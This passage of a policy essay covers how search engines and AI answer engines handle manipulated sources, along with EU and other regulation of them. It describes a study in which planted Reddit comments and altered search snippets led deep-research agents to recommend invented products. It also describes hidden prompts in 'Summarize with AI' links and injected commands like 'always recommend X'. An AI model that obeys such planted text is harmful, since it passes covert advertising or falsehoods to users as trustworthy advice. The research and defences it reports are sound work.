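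Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* reported in June that Google had not explained how it would enforce the rule. eWeek's *Google's AI Search Crackdown Puts Australian Businesses and Regulators on Notice* predicted that the first real sign of enforcement would be Google notifying site owners of manual actions.

### Thirteen words on somebody else's page

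Google penalises sites, but a manipulator does not need to own one. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech studied deep-research agents, AI systems that run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. They asked 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved came from platforms where users write the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The agents kept retrieving the same few pages for different questions. One retrieved the same YouTube page for all 11 questions in a set about comparing products.

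An attacker can therefore search for a topic, note which Reddit thread keeps appearing, and add a comment to it. The attacker does not need to know how users will word their questions or what the agent will search for. In one example, the researchers added a sentence recommending Sol Azteca, an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin, Texas. In its report, the agent then called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread.

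The researchers used software to intercept the search results on the way to the agent and add about 13 words to the snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows for each page. They did not post anything online. The table gives the results when they altered one page per topic.

| Agent | Runs in which the agent received the altered page | Share of those runs that named the planted item | Share of all runs that named it |
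|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The last column is the product of the other two (for Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307). Across all runs, the attack succeeded 22% to 37% of the time. The higher range in the paper's summary, where 38% to 51% of generated reports cited the planted text, comes from the middle column, which counts only runs where the page came up.

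Even those rates apply only if the search engine puts the new comment in its snippet, which an attacker cannot arrange. A second test avoided this by giving the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 planted words at the end. With up to three altered threads per topic, 18% to 31% of all reports named the planted item. These results still apply only if moderators leave the comment up.

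After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said that people were already planting such comments there, and they changed their moderation. The researchers then tested 460 questions about supplements and got an agent to recommend a nonexistent compound in 46 of its reports, or 10%.

None of the defences they tried worked well:

- Blocking eight platforms with user-written content stopped the attack but also removed about a sixth of one agent's sources. Zhang and colleagues say this makes the reports worse, although the average score from an AI judge fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and misses the value of first-hand experience.
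- Filtering out text with high perplexity failed because the planted text was more fluent than real comments, so the filter would have removed the real ones first.
- Comparing a finished report with a clean one on the same question revealed little, because the attack changes only a sentence or two.

They also considered having a language model screen every comment. They estimated that this would increase an agent's model calls by 7% to 11%, but reported no test of its accuracy.

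The test covered only open-source agents, because attacking ChatGPT's or Gemini's would have meant publishing false comments on the real web. However, the researchers found that 12.1% of the sources Gemini's research agent cited were user-written. OpenAI's agent used such sources much less, according to Search Engine Journal.

Demoting all of Reddit because of one comment would hurt far more honest users than manipulators. Google's policy on user-generated spam instead advises site owners on how to keep such posts out, which leaves much of the work to volunteer moderators. Search Engine Journal reports that Google has added labels giving context to some Reddit material in AI Overviews. These may help readers judge where a claim came from, but they do not stop Google from using it.

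### How other companies treat sources

Microsoft's guidelines for appearing in Bing prohibit prompt injection, which means putting instructions to a language model in a web page. According to Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, Microsoft also investigated "Summarize with AI" links and found hidden prompts designed to make assistants recommend particular companies. A user who clicks such a link to get a summary unknowingly gives the assistant the company's instructions too. This trick needs no SEO, because the user has already found the page.

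OpenAI has told publishers that any public website can appear in ChatGPT's search. This gives small publishers a chance, but they learn little from it about how ChatGPT assesses their reliability.

Outside tests show more about what the companies' systems do. In the study by Allaham and Diakopoulos, Microsoft's Copilot cited AI-written pages far more often than Perplexity or ChatGPT did. Copilot also accounted for most of the citations of the Pravda network in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues. ChatGPT did worse than Google's products in NPR's test on close House races. The tests used different questions at different times, so they can't be used to rank the companies, but they suggest that a company can be good at avoiding one kind of poor source and bad at avoiding another.

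### Publishers against the site reputation rule

Google's rule against site reputation abuse has met more organised opposition than its other spam rules. Many newspapers earn money from sponsored sections, shopping reviews and discount codes supplied by partners. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* reports that Google widened the rule in November 2024, and that publishers complained a manual action could remove these sections from search almost overnight. In April 2025 several European media associations asked the European Commission to intervene, accusing Google of "non-transparent manual penalty adjustments" and inconsistent enforcement (MLex's *Google’s 'site reputation abuse' policy infringes EU's DMA, publishers say* (2025) carries their statement).

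The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy on 13 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to treat the businesses that depend on them fairly. Companies that break this law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide annual turnover. The Commission said the policy seemed to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites", as JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) reports. Google replied that it was protecting users from spam, and by May 2026 it had offered changes.

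Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced the outcome on 28 August. Since 30 August, manual actions under this rule have not affected search results in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead treat the section as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. A casino page on a medical site would then compete with other casino pages without the help of the site's reputation. The penalty still applies to searches from elsewhere.

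A Commission spokesman welcomed what he called the "repeal" of the policy and said the Commission would monitor how Google applies the new one, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). Google describes the change as an adjustment to its enforcement and says it is still committed to the policy.

ITIF's *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) argues that European users will now see more spam. ITIF is an American think tank that opposes much of the EU's regulation of technology companies. It gives no measurements, and it wrote only days after the change. Separating a section from the main site should eventually remove most of the advantage the rule was meant to prevent. But Google says that a separated section does not lose the main site's ranking signals immediately, so a page that needs only a few days of traffic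 could still benefit.

The change matters less for disinformation than for advertising, because false news stories rarely appear in rented sections and the rule exempts syndicated news and users' posts. But it also shows that Google takes a legal risk when it penalises publishers manually. A newspaper demoted for publishing falsehoods could make much the same complaint that the penalties are opaque and inconsistent.

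### European law on search and chatbots

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, including risks to elections and public debate. It does not ban false information. Google Search and Bing have had these duties since 2023. On 31 August 2026 the Commission extended them to ChatGPT, which it designated a "very large online search engine". The threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search, according to *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (Southern, 2026).

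Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, list the duties as risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits, access to data and public reports. The duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions about them to be settled only as the Commission supervises OpenAI. The company had until the end of November to comply, so it is too early to judge the effect. Access to data may be the most useful duty for research on disinformation, if it lets researchers see how often users get false answers.

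In *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Bentzen (2025) notes that the Act also includes a Code of Conduct on Disinformation. It succeeds the voluntary code under which Google refused to use fact-checks. Companies can choose which of the new code's commitments to sign.

Sanctions are stricter but cover only named outlets. In March 2022 the EU banned the distribution of RT and Sputnik, and it has since added other Russian outlets. The Commission told Google that year that the ban also applied to links and extracts in search results. A search engine only has to recognise the publisher to follow such a rule, not judge whether an article is true. Chatbots have still cited sanctioned outlets in several tests, including the Demos study of the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Blocking an outlet's own addresses also leaves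 copies on other sites accessible, including those in the Pravda network, which exists to republish such material.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires anyone who uses AI to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest to disclose that the text is AI-generated. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This exemption covers newspapers whose reporters use AI to tidy their prose, but a content farm could also claim it by naming an editor who does not review the articles. The operators of Storm-1516's fake French newspapers already hide who they are and are unlikely to label their articles. A label would also not show whether an article was true.

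### Action elsewhere

China has required both visible and metadata labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The law is broader than the EU's, but it does not address the business that GEOHunter mapped, in which vendors publish paid articles for AI assistants to find. Such articles are covert advertising whether a person or a model wrote them. Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 Chinese case in the OECD's database of AI incidents, in which models allegedly recommended fictitious or poor-quality products after someone planted material for them.

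The US Federal Trade Commission requires advertisers to label paid advertisements clearly, and Wen and colleagues want policymakers to extend this kind of rule to AI answers. According to eWeek, Australia's competition regulator finished a five-year inquiry into digital platforms in June 2025 and warned that generative AI creates new risks to consumers and competition, though this warning is not yet a rule about AI answers.

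### Proposals for governing GEO

In June 2026 Wen and colleagues set out the fullest proposals so far for governing generative engine optimisation (GEO). They distinguish honest GEO from malicious GEO by truthfulness. An honest publisher makes accurate facts easier to find, while a malicious one invents statistics and endorsements or inserts commands such as "always recommend X". Google's distinction depends on purpose instead. The truthfulness test would allow the clinic to keep adding real references to its advice.

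Their first concern is that users cannot see which pages an AI answer engine considered and rejected. They propose a panel explaining why the engine gave its answer and a button that shows alternative evidence. They would also have regulators require companies to describe in general terms how they select sources. Somebody using Gemini might then learn that the BBC and Reuters had been unavailable to it.

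They also want independent audits. An auditor would send the same questions to several engines every day for two weeks and then weekly, and record which sites each answer cited. They put the cost at $50 to $300, low enough for a university department or a small newsroom. In a trial with 30 questions and seven models from OpenAI and Google, they reworded each question and compared the sites cited. With Google's models, the cited sites changed for every question. Some of these changes would have happened without rewording, since Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini's sources overlapped by less than half when they ran the same query twice. An audit would therefore need to repeat each question several times before blaming a change on manipulation.

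The most contested proposal is to label answers that rely on sources with a commercial interest. Critics object that such labels would often be wrong and may make readers distrust accurate answers. Wen and colleagues respond that engines should label only clear cases, such as a page whose code marks a link as sponsored or contains an affiliate link, and test the wording on users first.

This would reduce false alarms, but it would mostly label advertisers who had already declared themselves. In the network that GEOHunter found, the articles pose as independent recommendations, and a vendor could leave out the markers. Readers might then trust the unlabelled answers more. Wen and colleagues also propose that companies demote sources that hide paid influence. That would give vendors a reason to declare it, but only if the companies could find those who don't. The label would not address state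 propaganda, because it doesn't advertise a product.

Other critics think that better filters will make new rules unnecessary, or that existing citations already let users check an answer. Wen and colleagues reply that a filter for false claims would not reveal who had paid for a true claim, and that citations show only the sources an engine chose. Both replies are sound for advertising, but against disinformation a filter that reliably caught false claims would be more useful than any label. The filters tested so far let many false claims through.

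In *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI*, a paper for the Forum on Information and Democracy, Şimşek (2026) argues that inventing a story is cheap while checking one is expensive, and that AI summaries take away the visits to news sites that fund the checking. His proposals include subsidies for news organisations, levies, licence fees from AI companies and a duty on AI services to link to news sources. Subsidies could help fill the gaps left when local newspapers close, which neither spam rules nor labels can do. They would also give governments some power over which publishers count as reliable, so much would depend on who distributed the money.
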